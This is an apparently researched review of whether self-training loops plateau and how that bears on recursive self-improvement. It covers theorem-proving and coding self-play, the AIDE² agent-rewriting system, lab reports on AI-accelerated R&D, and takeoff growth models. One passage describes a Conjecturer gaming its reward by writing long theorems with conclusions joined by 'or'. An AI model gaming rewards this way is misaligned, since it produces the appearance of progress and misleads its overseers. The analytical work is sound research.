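Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one did. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted as they had predicted. After about 4 million attempts, it began to write long theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The Solver got more practice theorems it could learn from than with the Guide, but it proved fewer targets.

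The drift had only a small effect on the asymptote, however, which was 65.5% without the Guide, 1.6 points lower than with it. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit, since asymptotes varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the Guide led at every point in training, so the benefit is probably real but small.

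Showing the Conjecturer the unproved targets seems to have mattered more. Without the targets or the Guide, it wrote many difficult theorems, but the Solver did no better than the baseline. An untrained Conjecturer beat the baseline but did worse than one that saw the targets and kept training, with or without the Guide. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the untrained Conjecturer wrote and had too little left to practice on.

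The loop also needed a remedy for entropy collapse. When the researchers trained the Solver with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, the Solver's entropy fell quickly and it began to prove each theorem either every time or never. Neither outcome earns the Conjecturer any reward, so it stopped learning. With the Guide and the practice theorems, the loop then reached essentially the same asymptote as CISPO alone.

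These experiments fit the method reading well. The baseline stalled because it got no reward on the targets it couldn't prove, and adding relevant practice theorems raised the plateau. But the new curve also has an asymptote, which leaves a third of the targets unproved. Some of those may be impossible to prove, because translating a problem into Lean can introduce errors that make it false, and the team relied partly on GPT-5 mini to remove such cases.

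The loop also depended on people, although Lean checked the proofs. They chose the targets, and they wrote the Guide's rubric after a long test run in which they read the Conjecturer's theorems, identified the flaws and told the Guide to mark them down. The penalty for "or" clauses therefore reflects human judgement about one fault, and the rubric may not catch new ones. Bailey and colleagues expect that a Guide that never learns won't be enough for the hardest problems, because which practice theorems are useful will change as the Solver improves.

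### GASP: practice problems for code

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to programming in *GASP*. They started with Absolute Zero, a loop that checks its answers by running code. They argue that the problem with this loop is that many hard problems are not worth learning from.

The "goalposts" were 146 of 601 human-written questions that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved in 100 attempts, either before or during several runs of ordinary RLVR. An Absolute Zero model had also failed on all of them. The model reads a goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma", which the system accepts if the model solves it on 30% to 70% of attempts. Without seeing the goalpost again, the model then writes a harder version of the lemma, the "lift", which the system accepts if the success rate is 10% to 50%.

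One goalpost was to find the largest area a man in iron armour could reach on a grid, where any magnet next to him would hold him in place. The lemma was to find the largest connected open space in a maze, and the lift added diagonal connections.

The table shows the results on 216 newer questions.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.55% | 29.68% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.49% | 31.15% |
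| RLVR on human-written questions | 18.91% | 33.10% |
| GASP | 18.26% | 33.69% |
| GASP and RLVR together | 19.93% | 34.46% |

GASP did about as well as RLVR on the 216 human-written questions, and the two together did slightly better than either alone. The version chosen from each run was the one that scored best on these same questions, which probably makes all the trained models look a little better than they are.

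Three runs of GASP together solved 11 of the 146 goalposts, counting a goalpost as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. The individual runs solved six, three and three, and only one goalpost was solved by more than one run. The model did not solve these problems reliably, and often failed a goalpost that it had solved at the previous point in training. The scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time after about 50 rounds, so nobody knows where GASP would level off.

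### Three conditions for a loop that keeps improving

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a loop stalls when it produces more data without increasing how much the model can learn from it.

How much a model can learn from data depends on the model as well as the data. A list of even numbers contains almost nothing to learn because a short rule generates it, and a list of coin flips contains nothing to learn because no rule predicts it. An encrypted message has a pattern, but it looks as random as coin flips to a model with too little computing power.

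This is measured by comparing how well a model predicts the data before and after training on it. If the model needs 1,000 bits to encode a batch before training and 400 afterwards, it has learned about 600 bits of structure. If the number only falls to 990, the batch was either already familiar or too hard.

They propose three conditions for a loop that keeps improving:

1. **Asymmetric co-evolution.** Setting and checking a task is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a solver that is better than itself. The better solver must then take over setting and checking, or the tasks will become too easy.
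2. **Capacity growth.** The model needs more parameters, or more reasoning time per problem, as the material becomes richer.
3. **Proactive information seeking.** The system must look for outside sources that address its current failures. A fixed collection of documents, like the one in SPICE, is not enough.

In a small experiment with programming tasks, the amount of learnable information rose and fell sharply over repeated rounds of self-play, while the solver got worse and the questions became repetitive. Another experiment measured how much structure models of different sizes found in the same kind of data. The amount rose with size and then fell, possibly because the largest models memorised the data.

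These results fit the team's diagnosis, but the team didn't build a loop that meets all three conditions, so the proposed fix is untested. They also acknowledge that few researchers have validated the measure and that some learnable information may be useless for the task.

Their argument accepts part of premise (2). They hold that a closed loop is limited by the information already in the model, although training can make some of it more usable. Two of their three conditions add something from outside, one a larger model or computing budget and the other new sources. On this account, researchers can repair stalled loops only by opening them.

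### A test that would separate the two readings

A single repair that moves a plateau does not establish whether plateaus come from separate faults in the method or the loop is approaching a bound. Over many repairs, the gain from each should stay about the same if the faults are separate, and shrink if the loop is approaching a bound.

To test this, researchers could run a loop until it levels off, fix the fault, run it until it levels off again, and record each gain. They would need to repeat this many times. The table shows the total gain in three hypothetical cases where the first repair adds 8 points on a scale with no maximum.

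| Repairs so far | Every repair gains 8 | Each gains half as much as the last | The nth gains 8/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 14 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 80 | 16 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 800 | 16 | 41.5 |

If the first repair gains 8 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes 16. If the nth repair instead gains 8/n points, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. After three repairs the two totals differ by less than a point, so shrinking gains alone wouldn't prove that there is a bound.

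*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) has some of the most relevant data so far. In this system, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 improves a 35-billion-parameter model by studying its failures, writing or downloading training examples, and retraining it. This is not self-training, because a different model chooses the data, but the loop stalls in a similar way. When it does, the system gives the agent new information: a finer breakdown of the failures, harder questions or related tests.

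Some of the faults were ordinary. On one test of long documents, the model had stalled at 87.2%. The agent found that only some of the model's training examples contained worked reasoning, and that the model often rambled until its answer was cut off. After the agent added reasoning to all of the examples, the score rose to 90.3%.

For three tests, the paper gives scores after two successive additions of related or harder material.

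| Test | Stalled score | After first addition | After second addition | Gains | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents (LongBench v2) | 55.00 | 56.63 | 58.12 | 1.63, 1.49 | 4%, 3% |
| Following instructions in long texts (LIFBench) | 89.76 | 92.14 | 93.61 | 2.38, 1.47 | 23%, 19% |
| Finding one of two similar passages (MRCR v2) | 94.00 | 96.40 | 98.57 | 2.40, 2.17 | 40%, 60% |

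The second addition gained fewer points on all three tests, as the limit reading predicts. But scores for the same model vary by about half a point between evaluations, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Whether the gains shrank also depends on the scale, because on the last test the second addition gained fewer points but removed a larger share of the remaining errors. Researchers would do better to track a measure with no maximum score, such as the difficulty of the hardest problems the model solves reliably.

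Another result from the same paper favours the method reading. The three kinds of information raised the average score on four tests by 1.6, 3.8 and 2.3 points when the system used each one alone, and by 7.1 points when it used all three. The separate gains add up to 7.7, so the repairs barely overlapped. If they had all been approaching the same nearby bound, combining them should have gained little more than the best one did alone.

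The order of repairs also matters. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the practice theorems brought no gain with CISPO because entropy collapse was still limiting the loop. A researcher who tried only that repair might have concluded that the loop had reached its limit. One repair with no gain is therefore weak evidence of a bound, and a fair test would try repairs in combination.

Finally, the test would have to keep the outside signal constant. The additions in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* gave the agent new tests to learn from, and the Guide's rubric gave the Conjecturer the benefit of people's reading. If gains continue only when each repair brings in more outside help, premise (2) could still be true of closed loops. The entropy studies come closest to the right design because they change how the model learns from its attempts without changing the answer key. But they mostly compare different fixes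 for one fault, and a proper test would fix a series of different faults in the same loop.

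## Whether recursive self-improvement depends on self-training

Many fixes for stalled self-training loops worked by adding something from outside the model. This is compatible with the plateau argument if AI would have to improve itself mainly by self-training (premise 3) and outside help would arrive too slowly to matter (premise 4). Both premises are about how AI research works in practice, and some direct evidence on them has appeared since 2025.

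### Four ways for AI to improve AI

AI can help to build better AI in at least four ways.

| Route | What changes | Does the new system train on the old model's outputs? | What decides whether to keep a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | The model's parameters | Yes | An answer key, a proof checker, a vote or the model's own verdict |
| Rewriting the software around a model | Instructions, memory and search strategy | No, the model stays the same | Scores on a set of tasks |
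| Finding better training methods | The learning algorithm or network design | Only if developers choose such data | How well a model trained with the new method performs |
| Building data and environments | The material the next model learns from | Often | Automatic checks on the material, then the next model's performance |

A language model only writes text, so developers add software, called a harness, that shows it the task, runs the code it writes and chooses which attempts to build on. A better harness makes the system more capable without changing the model.

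Better training methods are closest to what Good had in mind, and agents already do small pieces of this work well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model that beat its human baseline. It also mentions OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but notes that OpenAI's 81-page document about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include this claim.

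Building data and environments depends most on self-training. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, developers can train the next model on maths problems that the current one wrote and that passed a check. They also build virtual environments in which a model learns by trial and error. If most future gains came from this route, premise (3) would be partly true, although the checks would keep the loops from being closed.

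Rewriting a harness and testing a training method rely on experiments. Suppose an agent expects a model to learn faster if it sees easy examples first. It writes a program that trains one small model that way and another on the same examples in random order, then tests both on new problems. The agent may have come up with the idea and written the whole program, but the scores depend on billions of calculations that it could not do without running the program. If the easy-first model scores 58% and the other 61%, the agent's confidence in its idea doesn't change the result. The experiment is therefore an outside signal, even if it runs on the same computer as the agent and no person is involved.

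An experiment only corrects mistakes about what it measures, so the agent can't learn from these scores whether the idea would still work in a model a thousand times larger.

### AIDE²: an agent whose code another agent rewrites

The best-documented test of the software route comes from Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system called AIDE², which has two loops, one inside the other:

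- **The inner loop.** A research agent receives some code and a score to improve. It edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget, then submits one version. The system grades that version on data the agent has never seen, and averages the grades over a set of tasks.
- **The outer loop.** Another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. The system keeps the rewrite only if its average grade is the highest so far.

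The tasks included training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles from programming contests and improving the harnesses of other agents. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model changed during the run, so AIDE² improved without any self-training.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them (numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85), and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two repeat runs also raised the grade, but accepted only two and four rewrites.

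The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
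| Built by engineers | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Version 85 beat the starting version on all four. It clearly beat the engineers' agent on programming contests and did about as well as it did on research code. The weather result is the most striking, but it comes from one task and three runs.

Some of the rewrites fixed a familiar problem, a lack of variety among attempts. The starting version always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early draft. Version 85 divides its attempts among five strategies and regularly continues the best solution with a different strategy. It also gives the model short summaries instead of the full history of the run, which shortened the typical prompt by a factor of 7 to 50. Another rewrite fixed a faulty scoring script that failed a whole task if any test case failed. That fix may explain part of the rise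 in the grade, but not the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

AIDE² is less recursive than its name suggests. Weco's engineers built the agent that did the rewriting, and it stayed the same throughout the main run. Only the agent it edited improved. In Good's argument, a better machine is also better at designing the next machine, so the important test is whether an improved agent is better at rewriting agents.

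Srikanth and colleagues call this the ignition test. They started six new runs from version 47, each with 50 steps. Version 47 did the rewriting in three runs and the engineers' agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Version 47 reached its final level after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were only three runs each. The test shows no clear sign that the gains compound, but it suggests that an agent produced by about four days of automated search can do this job about as well as one that took engineers two years.

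### Whether AIDE² is levelling off

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of learning by itself, because keeping the best of many noisy scores produces new records even without learning. If the grades of the starting version and all 99 rewrites were random draws from the same distribution, we would expect 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 new records, or about 4.2. The three runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. The outside benchmarks show that the accepted versions are better than the starting one, but not that later rewrites built on earlier ones, since 99 separate attempts to improve the original agent might also have found a good version.

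Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. This is weak evidence of slowing, because with a steady success rate, five or more of the seven would fall in the first half more than a fifth of the time.

The outside benchmarks are more informative. Between the starting version and version 47, scores rose on all four. Between versions 47 and 85, only the programming contest score clearly rose, and the other three changed by less than their margins of error. The original run finished with a grade of 0.778, close to the averages of 0.780 and 0.782 from the six runs of the ignition test, so the loop may be approaching a plateau near 0.78 for this model and these tasks. Longer runs would be needed to confirm this.

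If so, self-training is not the only kind of improvement that plateaus. A harness can improve a fixed model's performance only up to a point, just as a training method can improve a model only up to a point on a fixed set of problems. This helps the plateau argument somewhat, because its supporters could replace premise (3) with the claim that every route to improvement plateaus.

Progress on one route can also make up for a plateau on another. In programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash with the version 85 software scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting software scored 1,796. On machine-learning competitions, however, the new software made no measurable difference to Fable 5. A better model can make a new harness worthwhile, which can in turn help researchers find the next training method. A plateau on one route therefore limits recursive self-improvement only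 if the others stall as well.

Agents can also improve their own software in fields where no program can grade the answers exactly. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a fixed model rewrite its own instructions, skills and memory for legal work. The share of new tasks passed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The system had an outside signal because it learned from a collection of documents and from feedback on its practice tasks, though it had no help from a stronger model.

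### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic reports that its Claude models lead about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own post gives that figure for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how well those models rate work by similar models.

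The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

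METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November 2026, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Spanish-language news site Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in a document published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

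Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

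Employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

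Large individual gains can also come with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

These findings count against premise (4). Even if self-training loops stall, something has overcome the stalls quickly enough for progress at one leading company to speed up. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

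They provide much less evidence about premise (3), because the public can't see what is driving the acceleration. Some of the gains could come from reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, and some from better algorithms or data. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

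OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

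### Research without a fixed score

The laboratories' figures mostly concern well-defined tasks, where a benchmark or test can show whether the work succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that have no such measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble those it was built for.

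For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, graphics processors for experiments and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original paper's authors then reviewed.

Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical problem without help. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas also resembled those of the human authors.

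The problems came from how the two agents acted on those ideas. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

Feedback from other AI systems on their drafts didn't help the agents much. In about fifteen rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed the serious ones with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research.

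Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts as training rewards if the reviewer can recognise good research more reliably than an agent can produce it. But both papers in their experiment were bad, so it can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or would reject everything. Majority voting and self-marking also looked useful at first, but Shafayat and colleagues' results show that a model can collapse when it is trained on rewards from an unreliable judge.

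The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures. But the unreleased models behind the latest acceleration at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, and they may do better than either model tested.

The results are compatible with METR's because AI can double the pace of a company's research while people choose the projects, even if it can't yet run a project alone. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. How much AI's inability to run projects alone limits recursive self-improvement depends on how much of AI development needs open-ended research rather than improving a predefined score.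 Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion.

### Whether a shortage of data brings the limit back

Even if AI can improve AI without self-training, the agents that do the research still have to learn how to do it. If research judgement is hard to learn from a model's own outputs, and there is little other data to learn it from, a version of the plateau argument still holds. In this version, the limit on self-improvement is the time it takes to collect the experience that good researchers have, rather than self-training loops that stall.

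There is some evidence that AI contributes less to developing ideas and hypotheses than to other parts of research. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, reports on Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude across the sciences. Scientists spend about 7.1% of their working time on ideas and hypotheses, but this work accounted for 4.2% of their sessions with Claude and 2.1% of those with its programming tool. Data analysis took 27.6% of their time and 33.7% of their sessions. The low share for ideas may reflect habit or a wish to keep the interesting work as much as any weakness in the model.

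Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, thinks that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. Transformer sets out the case in several steps:

1. AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making chips.
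2. Much of the data for these skills doesn't exist. Some of the knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run.
3. Learning more efficiently from data therefore doesn't solve the problem, because an efficient learner still needs something to learn from.
4. People can create the missing data, but only slowly. Suppose every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions. Reed expects that it would take months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.
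5. Such delays would add up and stretch the takeoff over several more years.

Reed also doubts that an automated researcher would be good at inventing fundamentally new ways for models to learn, even if it were excellent at other research.

Peter McIntyre describes a similar problem in making training data. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for several leading AI companies, and he told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits the work. For example, to train a model to resist attacks hidden in the text it reads, the company needs specialists in such attacks, who are in limited supply. He thinks this could change, but said that trying to go too fast now would "just produce slop".

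Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects these obstacles to be overcome quickly. He notes that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more driving data for its self-driving cars. He infers that much more efficient learning must be possible, and thinks automated researchers would probably find a way to achieve it soon.

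They could then develop and test the new learning algorithm mostly in digital environments. An AI that can quickly learn law, a computer game and drug discovery has probably found a general way of learning, and would need only a small amount of human data to check that the method works elsewhere. Davidson also expects money to solve much of the problem, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

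The comparison with human learners probably understates how much data is needed. A teenager has spent about sixteen years watching moving objects, traffic and other people before the first driving lesson. But the comparison still shows that a learner can learn to drive without millions of examples of driving, the kind companies have to collect.

Davidson's answer to Reed also relies on AI researchers to invent the better learning algorithm, while Reed thinks this is what they will be worst at. The disagreement is therefore partly about which comes first, good research judgement or efficient learning. Learning efficiency is easy to measure. Researchers can give two algorithms the same 20 hours of practice on a new task and see which does better, so agents could search for improvements in the way AIDE² did, without much judgement about which problems matter.

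It is uncertain how far such a search would get. AIDE² found useful combinations of known techniques, and the rule it adopted for choosing between strategies comes from a 2002 paper. Its rejected proposals were also mostly standard techniques, and none of them was a new way for models to learn. But the system ran for only eight days and worked only on the software around a model, where a new learning algorithm could not have appeared.

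Research also produces some of the missing data. Whenever an agent predicts which of two training methods will work better and then runs both, it gets an example to learn from, often within hours, and a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments could collect many such examples. Judging whether a research programme deserves a year of work is harder to practise, because the answer can take a year or more and there are few past cases to study. Reed's delays may be short if progress depends mainly on the quick kind of judgement, but if it depends on the slow kind, more computing power would not shorten them by much.

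METR's finding that data was not an obvious bottleneck for the next 12 months slightly favours Davidson, but it concerns a company where human researchers supply the judgement. Neither side has evidence from a laboratory where AI supplies it. They disagree more about when AI can overcome a shortage of data than about whether it eventually can. Reed expects the shortage to add several years to a takeoff that others expect to take months, so his argument supports a slower takeoff and doesn't require a permanent plateau.

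## How a plateau enters models of takeoff speed

Researchers use growth models from economics to estimate how much an obstacle such as Reed's data shortage would slow a takeoff. A plateau in self-training could enter these models in four places, with very different effects on the estimate.

### The growth equation

Forethought's paper on explosion dynamics, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much AI work developers get from a given amount of compute. Then

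dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.75, or 1.68, times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, unless labour grows too.

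With human researchers, growth slows down unless their number keeps rising. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by A, because a system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting L = CA gives

dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

where k = δC^λ stays constant if the amount of compute does. More compute raises k, which makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

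The shape depends on the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but other authors use r for the ratio λ/β, which measures the return to research. Each of these quantities is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

The table shows three cases, all starting from A = 1 with λ = 0.75. It gives time as kt, so if k is 1 per year, kt = 3 means three years.

| β | Growth exponent | Return to research | Effect of doubling A on the growth rate | A at kt = 1 | A at kt = 2 | A at kt = 3 |
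|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.19 times as high | 3.2 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | No change | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 times as high | 2.4 | 5.1 | 9.4 |

In the first case, doubling A makes research 1.68 times as fast through extra labour, while harder ideas slow it by a factor of only 1.41. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, and A goes to infinity at kt = 4. Ord doubts that anybody expects this to happen literally. The vertical asymptote means the model must stop being accurate before then.

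In the last case, growth keeps slowing but never stops. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. At kt = 1 the fastest is only about 30% ahead of the slowest, but at kt = 3 it is 27 times ahead.

Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion. It counts how many researchers a company can run but leaves out research that makes each of them more intelligent, so he treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen. The model also assumes that people do no research, which is unlikely to be true early in a takeoff.

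### Four places for a plateau

The standard equation has no plateau. Ord notes that the equation treats diminishing returns as a power law, so they can slow the growth of A but never halt it. A modeller who thinks self-training plateaus matter has to change the model, and there are four candidate changes.

**A ceiling on A.** Ord adds a damping term to the equation that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. For the fastest case above, a ceiling of 10 could look like this:

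dA/dt = k A^1.25 (1 − A/10)

The table compares this with two of the earlier cases.

| kt | Exponent 1.25 | Exponent 1.25 with a ceiling of 10 | Exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 6 | No value after kt = 4 | 10 | 39 |

The ceiling of 10 slows initial growth by only a tenth, but A cannot grow past it. With a ceiling of 10,000, A would pass 1,000 at about kt = 3.3, almost exactly when it would without a ceiling.

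Up to kt = 3, the curve with a ceiling is very close to the curve with an exponent of 0.75, although the first is about to stop growing and the second will continue. Someone who measured A only during that period could not tell whether progress was approaching a ceiling or ideas were getting harder to find.

Two of the possible ceilings Ord lists resemble the limit reading. Training data may lack information that AI would need for some skills, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Growth may also stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, as would happen if a base model determined what all its successors could learn. Such a limit would cap A itself only if every route to better AI relied on closed loops.

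The method reading fits better with **a higher β**, because progress continues after each repair but the repairs may get harder to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think agents are so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, β is high for the kind of research AI can do. In the first table, A reaches 256 at kt = 3 when β is 0.5 and at kt = 12 when β is 1, so the same progress takes four times as long with the higher β.

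A plateau can enter a model as a **longer generation time**, which is the time between one system and the better system it helps to build. If A doubles every generation and a generation takes one month, A grows 4,096-fold in a year. If the training loop stalls each time, and finding and fixing the fault stretches a generation to three months, A grows 16-fold. This also fits the method reading, because the repairs work but take time.

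**An outside input that grows at its own pace.** Suppose that training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this case as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. If AI makes the second process a hundred times as efficient while the first stays the same, A rises only to 1.98. After that, A can grow only as fast as A₁ does. The paper calls the result a growth spurt.

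If plateaus reflect a limit on closed loops, a takeoff model can treat outside correction as an input, because a self-training system would improve only as fast as that correction arrives. Reed's recordings of factory workers would be one such input. Unlike a ceiling, the input keeps growing, and better AI may even speed up its growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable systems earn more money, which pays for more data and compute.

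Researchers disagree about how much data matters. One group argues that most algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same data, so data won't become a bottleneck. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering seems to give a one-time boost, but AI may be able to automate the production of data for later stages of training.

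Researchers who reject premise (3) would leave the equation alone, since for them a stalled self-training loop is one failed project among many.

### What self-training experiments can tell these models

The self-training experiments don't directly measure any of these quantities. They record how one model's score changes as training continues with a fixed method, whereas A describes how methods improve as research continues. In the growth model, a software fix like the one that raised Khatri and colleagues' asymptote would count as an increase in A.

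To estimate β from self-training, researchers would need to record how much work each successive repair took and how much it gained. To estimate generation time, they would need to know how long it takes before a better model helps build its successor. An experiment that trains a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds provides neither measurement, because the model never does any research.

Test scores also have a maximum, and A may not. Forethought's paper illustrates this with two measures of reliability. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly makes a mistake about once in 10 questions, and one that answers 99.9% correctly makes a mistake about once in 1,000. As the score approaches 100%, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity. The same system would therefore show a plateau on a chart of scores and an explosion on a chart of the time between mistakes.

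Efficiency could also rise without limit while AI remained poor at much of what people do. Ord raises this possibility because much recent progress relied on RLVR, and performance may plateau on tasks where no program can rate the answers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Progress on algorithms can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research.

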